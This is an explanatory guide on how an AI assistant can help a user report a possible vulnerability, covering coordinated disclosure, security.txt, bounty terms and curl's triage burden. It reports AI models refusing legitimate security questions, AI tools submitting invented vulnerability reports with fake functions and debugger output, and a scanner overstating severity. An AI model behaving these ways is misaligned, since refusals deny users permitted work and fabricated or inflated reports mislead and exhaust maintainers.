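# How an AI assistant can help a user report a possible security vulnerability

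## What an assistant can and cannot do when a user reports a possible flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's security rules should prevent, such as reading another person's files or shutting down a server remotely. Software companies and volunteer projects find many of these flaws in their own code. Outsiders find others, and some of them are ordinary users who come across a flaw by chance. Outsiders' discoveries are usually handled through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and the public learns of it once a fix exists or an agreed deadline passes. According to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC) has coordinated disclosures between finders and vendors since 1988. People now also take their discoveries to AI assistants,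 sometimes without knowing whether they have found a vulnerability.

A user finds that a customer's file crashes their document viewer every time they open it. They read on a forum that crashes of this kind can let an attacker take over a computer, and they ask an assistant what to do. In an ordinary chat, the assistant has the user's description and perhaps the file. It usually cannot see the vendor's private bug reports, so it cannot tell whether someone else has already reported the same crash.

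The user can't tell from the crash alone whether the bug is ordinary or a security vulnerability, because the viewer's window disappears either way. If the viewer ran out of memory and stopped, the bug is ordinary. If it wrote data past the end of the memory it had set aside, an attacker might be able to craft a file that makes the viewer run the attacker's own instructions, which would put anyone who opens attachments at risk.

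The customer's file, which crashes the viewer, is already a rough reproducer. A reproducer, which security researchers also call a proof of concept, is the smallest input or program that triggers a flaw. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain access, data or control. The customer does not need an exploit to report the crash, and the difference matters a good deal under AI developers' rules.

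### Who takes part

The finder is the person who discovers the flaw, and is usually also the reporter. The vendor is the company or project that publishes the product. In an open-source project, the report goes to a maintainer, who accepts changes to the code and publishes its releases, often as a volunteer.

The faulty code may be in a shared library rather than in the document viewer itself. Viewers commonly use such libraries to read images and fonts, and if the crash happens inside one, the viewer's vendor can only pass the report on. The project where the code originates is called upstream, and the products that include it are called downstream. Downstream parties include distributions, which package an operating system together with thousands of programs and have to ship the repaired library to their own users.

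A coordinator such as CERT/CC helps when the finder cannot reach the vendor or when a flaw affects many vendors. CERT/CC examines the report, decides whether to assist, contacts the vendor and helps notify downstream vendors. The flaw also needs a CVE identifier, a public number that everyone can use to refer to the same vulnerability. A vendor that is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to assign these numbers within a stated scope, should assign its own; otherwise CERT/CC does so in the cases it handles. The people and companies that run the software then have to install the fix, and CERT/CC notes that they often do so well after the vendor has released it.

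Few reports involve everyone on this list. CERT/CC reduces the process to repeatedly deciding what to do with the information and who else to tell.

### Private report, publication or silence

The finder can report the flaw privately, publish it at once, or say nothing. The harm each choice could do depends on whether the flaw is real, which the finder often does not know.

| Choice | If the flaw is real | If it is not |
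|---|---|---|
| Private report | The vendor can prepare a fix before attackers learn the details. Users remain exposed in the meantime, and the vendor may ignore the report. | Someone spends time checking it. The finder may learn why the behaviour is harmless. |
| Immediate publication | Users can take precautions at once. Attackers get the same details, possibly before any fix exists. | Users and the vendor deal with a false alarm in public, and the finder loses credibility. |
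| Silence | The flaw stays open to whoever finds it next, or already has. | Nothing. |

A finder who cannot tell a harmless crash from a serious one cannot know how much staying silent could harm other people, and a short report to the vendor may take an hour. This is true even when the finder has one of the good reasons CERT/CC lists for doing nothing, such as being busy, the code being someone else's, or the product having reached the end of its life.

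Publishing a flaw also warns users whose vendor will not answer, and it can be the right step when attackers already know of the flaw. CERT/CC may publish earlier than planned if it sees significant evidence of exploitation, and it sometimes issues an advisory before a patch exists. But nobody can take back a public post, and a finder who reports privately can still publish later, which is reason enough for someone who is unsure to start privately. The PHP2Shell case of October 2026 bears directly on the separate dispute over how long the flaw should then stay secret.

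A finder does not need to be certain before reporting a flaw privately, because the recipient does the triage (deciding whether a report is real, new and serious). The vendor has the source code, records of earlier reports and knowledge of what the program should do. It can run the file through a version of the viewer built to detect memory errors, and learn in minutes what the finder could only guess. Demanding proof of exploitability first would push an inexperienced finder towards writing an exploit, which is harder and more dangerous than sending a file. A refusal does not prove the finder wrong, because CERT/CC may decline valid reports if the severity is low or its staff lack time.

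The recipient still needs something to test. A vendor can start investigating from a version number, a file and a sentence about what happens when the viewer opens it, but not from a message that just calls the viewer insecure. Reports that come to nothing take up their readers' time, which has been a serious problem for the curl project, maintained by a small group.

### From a crash to a report

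Much of the assistant's useful work is asking routine questions. Which version of the viewer is the person using, on which operating system, and where did they install it from? Does the crash happen every time, and does it still happen in the newest release? If the file opens normally after an update, the vendor may have already fixed the flaw, and the person may not need to report it.

The assistant should also ask who controls the input. If a file emailed by a stranger crashes the viewer, the crash crosses a security boundary. But if the viewer crashes only after an administrator edits its settings by hand, an attacker would need administrator access first and would gain little from the crash.

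The next step is to make a reproducer, a small file that still triggers the crash. The person copies the file, deletes half its pages and opens it again. If the viewer still crashes, the deleted half wasn't needed; if it doesn't, the person restores that half and removes the other. If neither half causes a crash on its own, the flaw depends on both, and the person needs to make smaller cuts. Repeating this can shrink a long document to one page or a single damaged image. It also removes the customer's confidential text, which the person may have no right to send to anyone. An assistant that can run programs could automate the search, preferably on a disposable virtual machine. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how the company's models should behave, an assistant should act differently when its commands reach the user's personal computer than when they run in a disposable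 sandbox. The search should stop at the crash, because the report doesn't require going further.

All this works because the viewer runs on the person's own machine. If the person had instead changed a number in a web address and seen another customer's invoice, they would have no private copy of the website to test, and each further attempt might reveal another stranger's data. The evidence would then be a written record of what the person did, when they did it, and what appeared. The assistant can help write this record, with the stranger's details removed, but it should not suggest trying more numbers to see how far the problem goes.

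An assistant with web access can look for the right contact, for instance on the project's security page or in its website's security.txt, a text file at a fixed location that lists where to report vulnerabilities. It should open the page or file and check the address, since an address from a model's training data may be years out of date.

The report can be short. It needs the product and version, the conditions, the steps, the result and the reproducer, and it should separate what the person observed from what they suspect. A sentence such as "The viewer closes when it opens the attached file; I do not know whether an attacker could use this" is adequate. If the assistant changes this to "allows remote code execution", it presents a guess as fact, and the recipient must spend time disproving it.

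### Impact and secrecy

An assistant cannot confirm a flaw's impact on systems it cannot test. The limit is mostly access, since some current models are very good at such work. *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically to find previously unknown vulnerabilities and to chain exploits together. But even if a model finds a dangerous memory error in the viewer's source code, the code does not show how a particular hospital or bank has configured the program, or which protections its operating system adds. The assistant can therefore give only a conditional answer, explaining what kind of error would fit the crash and what the vendor would have to check.

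An assistant also cannot promise secrecy on anyone else's behalf. A finder who writes to CERT/CC accepts that CERT/CC makes the final decision about what it publishes on its own site. CERT/CC may share the details with downstream vendors so that they can prepare, and may bring the publication date forward. The finder also remains free to publish at any time. The assistant can tell the user what a recipient's published policy says and point out its exceptions.

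Sending the report is best left to the user. OpenAI asks its models to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and gives sending an email as an example. A premature message to a public mailing list would make the possible flaw public, whatever the user intended.

### What the AI developers allow

OpenAI's rules permit much of this help. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, its models should give neutral facts without detailed step-by-step instructions. If a user states an illicit aim, the model should refuse, even if it would give someone else the same information. If the aim is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume good intentions, and it should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. The assistant may therefore ask which version of the viewer crashed, but it should not ask whether the user plans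 to attack anyone as a condition of helping.

A good vulnerability report consists largely of exact steps, which conflicts somewhat with the rule against step-by-step detail. Another of OpenAI's rules eases this conflict by allowing its models to summarise, translate or reformat material that the user supplies, including some material the models should not write themselves, as long as they don't add missing parts or refine dangerous details. Under this rule, a model can turn the finder's own notes into a clear report but cannot complete a half-working exploit.

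These passages come from the October 2025 text, in which OpenAI acknowledged that its released models did not yet fully follow the document. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises. Both changes are relevant when a user claims to have found a critical vulnerability based on one crash.

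The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, forbids users to discover or exploit vulnerabilities in systems, networks or applications without the owner's permission. It exempts lawful security research on systems the user owns or operates, research the owner has authorised, and research within the scope of an authorised bug bounty programme (which pays for reports) or a vulnerability disclosure policy (an organisation's terms for accepting them). Shrinking the crashing file on one's own computer appears to fall within the first exemption. The person who saw a stranger's invoice would need permission to test further, but the list of prohibited activities does not include telling the company what has already happened.

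Automatic safeguards operate alongside these written rules and can block a permitted request. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. An earlier version of its help page on these safeguards listed vulnerability exploitation among the activities blocked by default, although exploitation has legitimate defensive uses. Verified users get fewer such interruptions through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. According to the program's current page, anyone can use the generally available models to review code, patch known issues and triage security alerts. Checking whether an exploit works may require approval.

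Individuals can apply only for the programme's lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers vulnerability triage and validation, independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure. They need a paid plan, a government-issued photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In return, Anthropic retains users' data, with exceptions for some organisations, and it warns that approved users may still have requests blocked. The tier suits researchers who report flaws regularly. Someone with a single document that crashes a program is unlikely to apply, so the help they can get depends on the default safeguards.

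OpenAI has a similar arrangement, which it launched as a pilot in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals can verify their identity online and that approved uses include responsible vulnerability research. By August OpenAI was also expanding Daybreak, a vetted programme with two tiers. The Next Web reported that the Blue tier offers general-purpose models without the system-level cyber guardrails, for work such as vulnerability discovery and patch validation, while the Red tier gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

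Both firms were responding in part to complaints. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI's partners had said earlier models sometimes refused legitimate security work. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates for many defenders across the leading models. Some refusals looked plainly mistaken. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) recounted how Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, rejected a question about new configuration options for git hooks, the scripts that a version-control program runs automatically. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that earlier material in a conversation could cause Claude to reject a harmless follow-up, so researchers had to start again. Both of these accounts date from April, before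 Anthropic reorganised its programme in October, and they show that false alarms happened but not how often.

Because earlier material in a conversation can trigger the safeguards, the viewer's user may want to keep the report in its own conversation, away from any speculation about how an attacker might use the crash. If the safeguards intervene anyway, the user can still write down the viewer's version and the steps that led to the crash without the assistant's help, and send them with the file.

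The only precise refusal figure in these reports comes from OpenAI's internal benchmark of requests involving exploit chains, authentication bypass and privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than one should have). GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests, while the standard GPT-5.6, with its guardrails on, completed 1.5%. Asking how to describe a crash and where to report it is a different kind of request, so the 1.5% doesn't show how often the standard model would refuse it.

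## Finding a company's security contact: the libexpat maintainer's search

The user whose document viewer crashes has to find out where its vendor accepts reports, which can take longer than writing the report. Sebastian Pipping, an unpaid volunteer who maintains libexpat, had the same problem with about 40 companies at once. Programs use the libexpat library to read XML, a text format for structured data. Manufacturers including Brother and Ford ship the library in their products.

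Pipping (2025) recounts in *Recursion kills* that Jann Horn of Google's security research team Project Zero emailed him in July 2022 about a flaw in libexpat. An XML document can define a short name that stands for a second name, which stands for a third, and so on. To follow the chain, libexpat called its own functions again at each link, and each call used more of the stack, a limited area of memory. A long enough chain (23,000 links on one machine) crashed the program. A crash was the realistic danger, though nobody could rule out that an attacker could do something worse.

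Pipping expected the repair to be too much for his spare time and put it off for a long time. In April 2024 he began looking for security contacts at companies that relied on the library, to ask for help. He found some easily and gave up on others. In a few cases he still does not know whether he had the wrong address or the company was ignoring him.

In his email, he first asked whether the recipient handled product security and, if not, asked them to forward the email to whoever did. He named one of the company's products that contained libexpat and mentioned an unfixed flaw without describing it. One company replied that it could not understand what he wanted. Another promised a patch after the autumn, although he had sent it no details. Others wanted proof of an attack on their own products, or had no staff to spare. Some discussions ended when he asked for a confidentiality agreement.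 The 40 or so emails led to two main partners, Siemens and a company that prefers not to be named. After about ten months of work, libexpat 2.7.0 fixed the flaw.

Pipping then checked whether 50 companies that use libexpat in hardware had a security.txt file. He reports in *Most IT companies fail to serve security.txt for RFC 9116 in 2025* (2025) that 39 of them, including HP, Intel and Sony, had none. A company without the file may still have a security team, but an outsider has to search for it.

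### What the file contains

*RFC 9116*, by Foudil and Shafranovich, defines the format. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in April 2022 as an informational document, so no website has to follow it. Each line of the file holds a field name, a colon and a value.

| Field | Value | Use to a reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Contact (required) | An email address, telephone number or web page | If there are several, the company prefers the first |
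| Expires (required) | A date and time | After this, nobody should rely on the file |
| Encryption | A link to an encryption key | Lets the reporter encrypt an emailed report |
| Policy | A link to the disclosure policy | May set out the scope and any permission to test |
| Canonical | The address or addresses where the file belongs | Should include the address the reporter opened |
| Preferred-Languages | Language codes, in no order of preference | If absent, English is a fair assumption |
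| Acknowledgments | A link to a page thanking earlier reporters | Shows whether the company credits people |
| Hiring | A link to security jobs | None for a report |

Suppose the document viewer's vendor publishes this file:

```
# Reports about our website and products
Contact: https://viewer.example/report
Contact: mailto:security@viewer.example
Expires: 2027-06-30T23:00:00Z
Policy: https://viewer.example/disclosure-policy
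Canonical: https://viewer.example/.well-known/security.txt
Preferred-Languages: en, de
```

The first line is a comment. The web form is listed before the email address, which means the vendor prefers to receive reports through the form. The form is also better for sending a confidential reproducer, because the browser encrypts the submission and the file lists no key for encrypting email. As of December 2026, the file expires in almost seven months, within the year that Foudil and Shafranovich recommend. The user still needs to read the policy, which may exclude older versions of the viewer or set conditions on publication.

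The file belongs in a folder called ".well-known" at the top of the website, and the site must serve it as plain text over an encrypted connection. Some sites also keep a copy at the top level, as older drafts allowed, but if the two differ, the one in ".well-known" counts. A file covers only the exact domain it came from, so one on the vendor's main site does not apply to its customer forum on a subdomain. It may also cover the vendor's products, including desktop programs.

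### Stale and forged files

A report sent to an address in an expired file may go to someone who has left the company, or to a domain that somebody else now owns. Foudil and Shafranovich think outdated information may be worse than no file. The user can treat an old address as a lead, but should confirm it on the company's current website before sending details.

A forged security.txt is harder to spot. An attacker who has broken into a website can replace the file, or redirect visitors to a copy elsewhere, and then receive vulnerability reports meant for the company. If the file has a Canonical line that doesn't list the address the user opened, the user should not trust the file. A company can also sign the file with OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting and signing messages. But an attacker can change the Canonical line and link to a different key, so a signature helps only if the user has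 a reason from outside the file to trust the key. For most people it is easier to compare the contact with the vendor's product security page and with an older copy of the file in a web archive. A contact on another company's domain is not suspicious in itself, because many companies receive reports through bug bounty platforms.

Most faults in these files are probably due to carelessness. *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025), by the website-monitoring company URIports, found Canonical mismatches in 26% of cases. Of the domains with a file, 45% gave no expiry date and 13% gave one that had already passed. An assistant that rejected every imperfect file would discard many working addresses, so it is better to tell the user what is wrong and look for a second source.

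### How many websites have one

In *Who You Gonna Call?*, Poteat and Li (2021) crawled the 100,000 highest-ranked websites weekly from January 2020 to April 2021, when the security.txt format was still a draft, apart from a six-week interruption. About 1% of these sites had a file at any given time, compared with 11–16% of the top 100. Because the ranking kept changing, they found 7,506 domains with a file in total, but these shared only 2,192 distinct files, one of which appeared on 2,025 domains. Counting domains therefore overstates how many organisations have adopted the format.

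In late 2021, Findlay and Abdou ran a larger crawl, described in *Characterizing the Adoption of Security.txt Files And their Applications to Vulnerability Notification*. They checked both possible locations for the file on each of the top million sites and found valid files on 4,864 of them, or 0.49%. They accepted files written to any of the earlier drafts, so outdated formatting does not explain the low number. Another 900 files had no contact field. Of the valid files, 56 gave the address security@example.com, apparently copied from the sample on the format's website.

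URIports found that the share of the top million domains with a security.txt file rose from 0.7% in April 2024 to 1.25% in 2025, or 12,510 domains. Only 44% of those files met the standard, though this was well above the 19% it had reported in *Security.txt Adoption and Frequent Implementation Mistakes*. Security researcher Scott Helme found slower growth in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026). He crawled the same kind of list and counted 9,927 valid files among the 819,002 sites that responded, about 10% more than in 2022. His 2022 count was therefore near 9,000, well above what URIports found two years later, so the two crawls must use different tests. It remains unclear how fast adoption is growing, but both crawls found files on around 1% of popular sites.

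Large companies are much more likely to have a security.txt file, at least in Germany. Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025), in *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, checked the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index. Ten had the file in 2023 and 35 had it in January 2025. Over the same period, the number with either the file or a public disclosure programme rose from 20 to 37. New European Union rules may have contributed, since two of the eight companies that answered the survey mentioned legal compliance as a benefit. The file is therefore a sensible first place to look for a large firm's security contact, but users of a small firm's product will probably need another route.

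### When there is no file

The next place to look is the vendor's product security page, which a web search for the company's name with "vulnerability disclosure" often finds. Neef and colleagues used the same search. This search mattered in 2023 because ten of the German companies had a disclosure programme but no security.txt. The page may list an address beginning with "psirt", which stands for product security incident response team. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), which compares Chile's disclosure rules with those of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, counts an advertised mailbox of this kind as an adequate channel, along with security.txt and a published bounty programme.

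If there is no such page, the company may still run a bounty programme, on its own site or on a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The user should read the terms before submitting the report through the platform's form.

Failing that, the user can write to "security@" followed by the company's domain. This is an old internet convention, and the name "security" appeared in 46% of the email addresses that Poteat and Li collected. But the address is still a guess, and when Neef and colleagues wrote to 26 such addresses that they had not seen published anywhere, 12 messages bounced. All four completed questionnaires from that round of emails came from the ten security addresses they had found by hand. Like Pipping's, the first message to a guessed address should therefore ask for the right person and name the product but leave out the details. The user can send the reproducer once someone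 at the company has answered.

General contacts come after these. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) examines services that exposed user data through links in text messages. Its researchers approached 165 of them through any public contact they could find, trying email first and then telephone numbers and web forms. Companies can also neglect the channels they publish. One service had a detailed reporting form, but its encryption key had expired nearly three years earlier.

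If none of these works, the next step is a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Pipping also reported the libexpat flaw to CERT/CC, after the fix was ready. Cullen (2025) writes in CERT/CC's public note that he did so to increase awareness. As the library's maintainer, Pipping could speak for it, which nobody could do for the abandoned code in the TARmageddon case.

### Bounty terms, safe harbour and legal risk

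A bounty programme's terms set out which products and websites people may test, which kinds of flaw the company pays for, and what testers must not do. They may forbid automated scanning, attempts to overload a service, or opening other customers' data. Pipping knew that many programmes exclude denial of service, so he withheld the expected impact of the libexpat flaw until a company had signed his confidentiality agreement. He did not want the company to dismiss the problem as a mere crash. A company could dismiss a crash in the document viewer in the same way. But an exclusion may only mean that the company will not pay, and the user can still send the report to the product security team.

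Some terms also forbid publication without the company's consent. A finder who accepts them may be unable to go public if the company never fixes the flaw, so the assistant should point out any such clause before the user agrees. But Poteat and Li say the policy of Wordfence, which makes a security plugin for websites, permits publication if the company doesn't acknowledge a report.

Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules when they find and report flaws. According to Poteat and Li's summary, Walmart's policy offered this to researchers who complied and listed actions that would break the rules. The promise covers only what the policy allows, and it binds only the company, not prosecutors or a hosting firm whose servers the company rents. One company told Neef and colleagues that some of its outside service providers had asked to be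 excluded from its bounty programme, so even a system that carries the company's name may be off limits to researchers.

These limits matter because testing someone else's live system can be a crime. The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and wanting to help does not by itself make access authorised. The legal risk is therefore much smaller for the user with the crashing viewer than for the person who saw another customer's invoice on a website. Foudil and Shafranovich warn that the presence or absence of a security.txt file neither grants nor denies permission to test. Permission has to come from the policy or directly from the company.

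Policies can be unclear on this point. Neef and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of policies on bounty platforms, which found many references to laws but little about what was out of scope or what the legal consequences might be. An assistant can find the relevant sentences and explain them in plain language. If they do not clearly allow a test, the user should ask the company in writing or consult a lawyer before trying it.

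### Why the assistant should look the contact up

In Poteat and Li's study, 14.4% of sites with a security.txt file changed the file's content during the observation period, and about a third of the changes they examined altered the contact information. An address that a model gives from its training data may therefore be outdated, and a model can also generate one that was never correct.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often this happens with the web links that models give as sources. They tested each link from ten models and research agents, and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the model, 5–18% of the links did not work, and 3–13% also had no archived copy and had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete,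 so some of these may have been real pages that it missed. Some of the systems that produced such links could search the web.

No one in that study asked for a security contact, and newer models may do better. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* is closer to this case. Netcraft, a security company, asked a model where to log in to 50 brands' services. The model gave 131 hostnames, but 34% did not belong to the brands, and most of those were unregistered or inactive. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found a similar error rate for phone numbers, but it counted any number that differed from the one on the brand's customer service page as an error, even if the number worked.

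An unregistered domain is more dangerous than a dead link. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) explains how attackers can register domains and GitHub accounts that models have invented, then serve malicious code to programs that refer to them. Someone who registered the domain of an invented security address could similarly collect vulnerability reports, including reproducers.

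When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in the models' final answers fell below 1%. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that were flagged as dead, and 7.5% of its final links still failed. The tool shows only that a page exists, and that page may belong to an impostor.

A web search does not establish who owns a page either. In a case study in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025), researchers set up a phishing site that claimed to be the only official source for an invented name. The AI search engine Perplexity accepted the claim with all eight models they tried, and flagged the real official site with warnings. Gizmodo has reported on scammers who plant false support numbers on trusted websites so that AI search tools will repeat them.

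The assistant should therefore start from a domain the user already has good reason to trust, such as the one in the viewer's "About" window or on the purchase receipt. It can fetch security.txt from that domain, follow links from there, and give the user the contact, the page it came from, and any expiry date. If it has no web access, it should not offer an address, but it can tell the user to open the vendor's website and add "/.well-known/security.txt" after the domain name, because that path is the same on every site.

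## Reporting to a small open-source project: curl

Suppose the document viewer closes only when it downloads a picture linked in the customer's file. Many programs use libcurl for such downloads, a shared library from the open-source curl project. If the flaw is in libcurl, the report has to reach curl's maintainers. In 2025, seven people handled all of the project's security reports, though its software runs on billions of devices.

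### From invented reports to real ones

Starting in April 2019, curl paid for vulnerability reports through HackerOne. Six years later, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, counted 520 reports. The team had confirmed 78 as vulnerabilities, accepted another 104 as ordinary bugs, and marked only 11 as "AI slop", the usual name for careless AI-written text.

The quality of the reports curl receives got much worse during 2025. According to Root.cz's *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení*, the share of reports that were confirmed fell from above 15% to below 5%, and about a fifth of the reports were obvious AI inventions. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one of these invented reports. It described a faulty function that curl does not contain, and included output from a debugger (a tool for inspecting a running program) for a crash that does not happen. A maintainer can discover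 that such details are false only by searching the code and trying the steps in the report.

Even the better reports were tiring to read. In his weekly email of 27 December 2025, Stenberg counted nine new reports, of which the team had confirmed one. The longest was 736 lines. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) reported that seven arrived within sixteen hours in January and that none was a vulnerability, though some were real bugs that took a long time to fix.

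The project stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026, after spending more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. It also left HackerOne for GitHub, the site that hosts its code, but went back on 1 March. Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake. GitHub emailed the full text of each report to the team, and the team couldn't turn this off. The team also couldn't publish rejected reports or hold a discussion hidden from the reporter.

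Fewer reports came in February, although Stenberg noted that invented ones had already reached the GitHub inbox. From March the volume rose again, but most of the reports were now good. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that the confirmed share had returned to 15–16%. Elektroniktidningen quotes him as saying that the AI tools had improved. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described a similar change, which suggests that the end of curl's bounty alone does not explain it.

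*Nödrop*, also from Elektroniktidningen, gives the pace of reports. The last row of the table covers a single delivery from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | 520 in total | 15% | 20% |
| 2025 | One every 50 hours | Under 5% | No figure |
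| April 2026 | One a day | 15–16% | About 30% |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

Anthropic had labelled all 45 findings as vulnerabilities. The curl team agreed with five, none of them above low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last described the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. Stenberg considered the findings high quality but thought Anthropic had been far too quick to call bugs vulnerabilities. He added that the team had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, which accounts for part of the low confirmation rate. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of reports had turned out to be ordinary bugs.

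By then the team was worn out. It had refused all vulnerability reports during July, and the backlog it feared did not appear when it started accepting them again. Stenberg counted seven reports in the first week of August, one of them real. But in October about ten reports a day arrived for several days in a row, and Stenberg announced that from the 26th the project would handle low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public.

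### Finding the private channel

In most other projects, a security report still starts in private. The first place to look is SECURITY.md, a text file in the project's code repository. The PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language, advises maintainers to state in it how to report a vulnerability, which versions still get security fixes, and roughly how soon to expect an answer.

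Projects on GitHub can also turn on private vulnerability reporting. The repository's security page then has a form that creates a private draft advisory, which the maintainers and the reporter can read. They can discuss the flaw there and prepare a fix in a temporary private copy of the code. If the project has no such form, SECURITY.md or the project's website may list a security address. If there is no address either, the user can open a public issue asking for a private contact, without hinting at where the flaw is.

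An issue is an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests. Anyone can read it, and GitHub emails it to people who follow the project, so deleting it later does not make the flaw secret again. A pull request, which proposes a change to the code, reveals even more because it shows the faulty lines. The PHP Foundation warns maintainers that a public change titled "fix SQL injection in login handler" itself discloses the flaw. A user who writes a fix should therefore attach it to the private report.

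curl's new rule is a deliberate exception. The team accepts that attackers will learn of minor flaws slightly sooner, and hopes in return that more people will help to assess and fix them. High and critical vulnerabilities still go to HackerOne. So can any report whose severity the finder can't judge, which is the right choice for someone who has only seen a crash. The curl team does not take vulnerability reports by email. An assistant's memory is a poor guide here, since the correct destination was GitHub in February 2026, HackerOne from March, and nowhere in July.

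### What each real flaw costs

If triage takes h hours per report and a share p of reports describe real vulnerabilities, maintainers spend h/p hours per real vulnerability. Stenberg puts the work at hours to days per report. At only 3 hours per report, maintainers spend 60 hours per vulnerability when p is 5%, and 20 hours when p is 15%. If the team also counts the 43% of reports that describe ordinary bugs, 58% of reports are useful, and each useful one takes about 5 hours.

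This assumes that false reports take as long as real ones. If a real report takes r hours, a false one takes f hours, and a fraction p of reports are real, maintainers spend r + f(1 − p)/p hours per real vulnerability. When p is 5%, they receive 19 false reports for every real one. Dismissing all 19 takes about 3 hours at ten minutes each, but 57 hours at 3 hours each. A convincing false report therefore wastes far more time than a silly one. ITPro quotes Stenberg making this complaint as early as January 2024.

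When p is higher, the team spends less time per vulnerability found, but its total work still depends on how many reports arrive. At 3 hours each, one report every 50 hours takes about 10 hours a week. One a day takes 21 hours a week, and ten a day would take 210, which is full-time work for more than five people. This is how reports could overwhelm the curl team in October even though most of them were sound.

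Producing reports, however, has become very cheap. Stenberg's talk includes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours. Contrast put the labour cost of the review alone at $128,000.

### What to check before sending

The user can reduce this burden by not sending a false report, which raises p, or by making a true report quicker to test, which lowers h.

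Besides checking the newest release, the user can try an older one. If the older version handles the same file correctly, the report should mention this, because the maintainers can then look for the mistake among the changes between the two versions.

The reproducer has to work on a computer other than the user's own. The user can test this by copying the file to a second machine and following the written steps exactly. ITPro quotes Stenberg's rule that nobody should report a vulnerability unless they understand it and can reproduce it. Someone who uses a document viewer can't be expected to explain a memory error in its code, but they can reproduce the crash. If an AI tool has found a supposed flaw by reading the code and the user can't reproduce it, the report isn't ready to send.

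A small reproducer also helps the maintainer work safely. The PHP Foundation tells maintainers never to run a stranger's reproducer on their own machine, and to treat even a crafted image as code. They have to set up an isolated environment and should read the reproducer before running it. A 200-byte file and a single command take much less of their time than a long script.

The report should also say who controls the input, since the PHP Foundation tells maintainers to ask who can trigger the problem and what an attacker would gain. In one case, curl's team fixed a mistake in how the program checked a website's certificate but refused to call it a vulnerability, because an attacker would first have needed privileges on the victim's computer.

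Duplicates are harder to rule out. The user can search the project's issues, published advisories and release notes, but can't see what others have reported privately. If a widely available AI tool found the flaw, someone else has probably found it too. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, warned of this in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

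Finally, the user should read which issues the project excludes and which limitations its documentation already describes. In May 2026 an AI scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but three were limitations described in the documentation. An assistant can do this well because it can compare the user's account with a long manual in seconds.

### A bad report and a good one

Both of these reports concern the same invented crash in an invented library, libpage, which the document viewer uses to read pages.

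```
Subject: CRITICAL remote code execution in libpage!!!

Dear Security Team,

I have discovered a severe buffer overflow in the function
page_parse_secure() that gives remote attackers complete control
of any affected system. All versions are likely vulnerable.
An attacker could craft a malicious document to steal data and
install malware. Millions of users are at risk. I recommend
robust input validation. Please confirm the CVE and my reward
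within 48 hours.
```

The library has no function called page_parse_secure(). A maintainer would look for it, perhaps in older versions too, and then close the report. The crash is real, but without a file or a version number, nobody can find it from this message.

```
Subject: libpage 3.2.1 crashes on a page width of -1

pageinfo, the tool that comes with libpage, crashes when it opens
the attached 212-byte file. The file sets a page width of -1.

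Version: 3.2.1 (newest release), from your website, on Ubuntu 26.04.
Version 3.1.0 prints an error and exits normally.

Steps: run "pageinfo small.page". It stopped with "Segmentation
fault" ten times out of ten, on two computers.

Who controls the file: my document viewer uses libpage to open
email attachments, so a stranger could send one.

I do not know whether an attacker could do more than cause a crash.
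I found nothing similar in your advisories or issues, and
SECURITY.md does not exclude crashes. I can test a fix.
```

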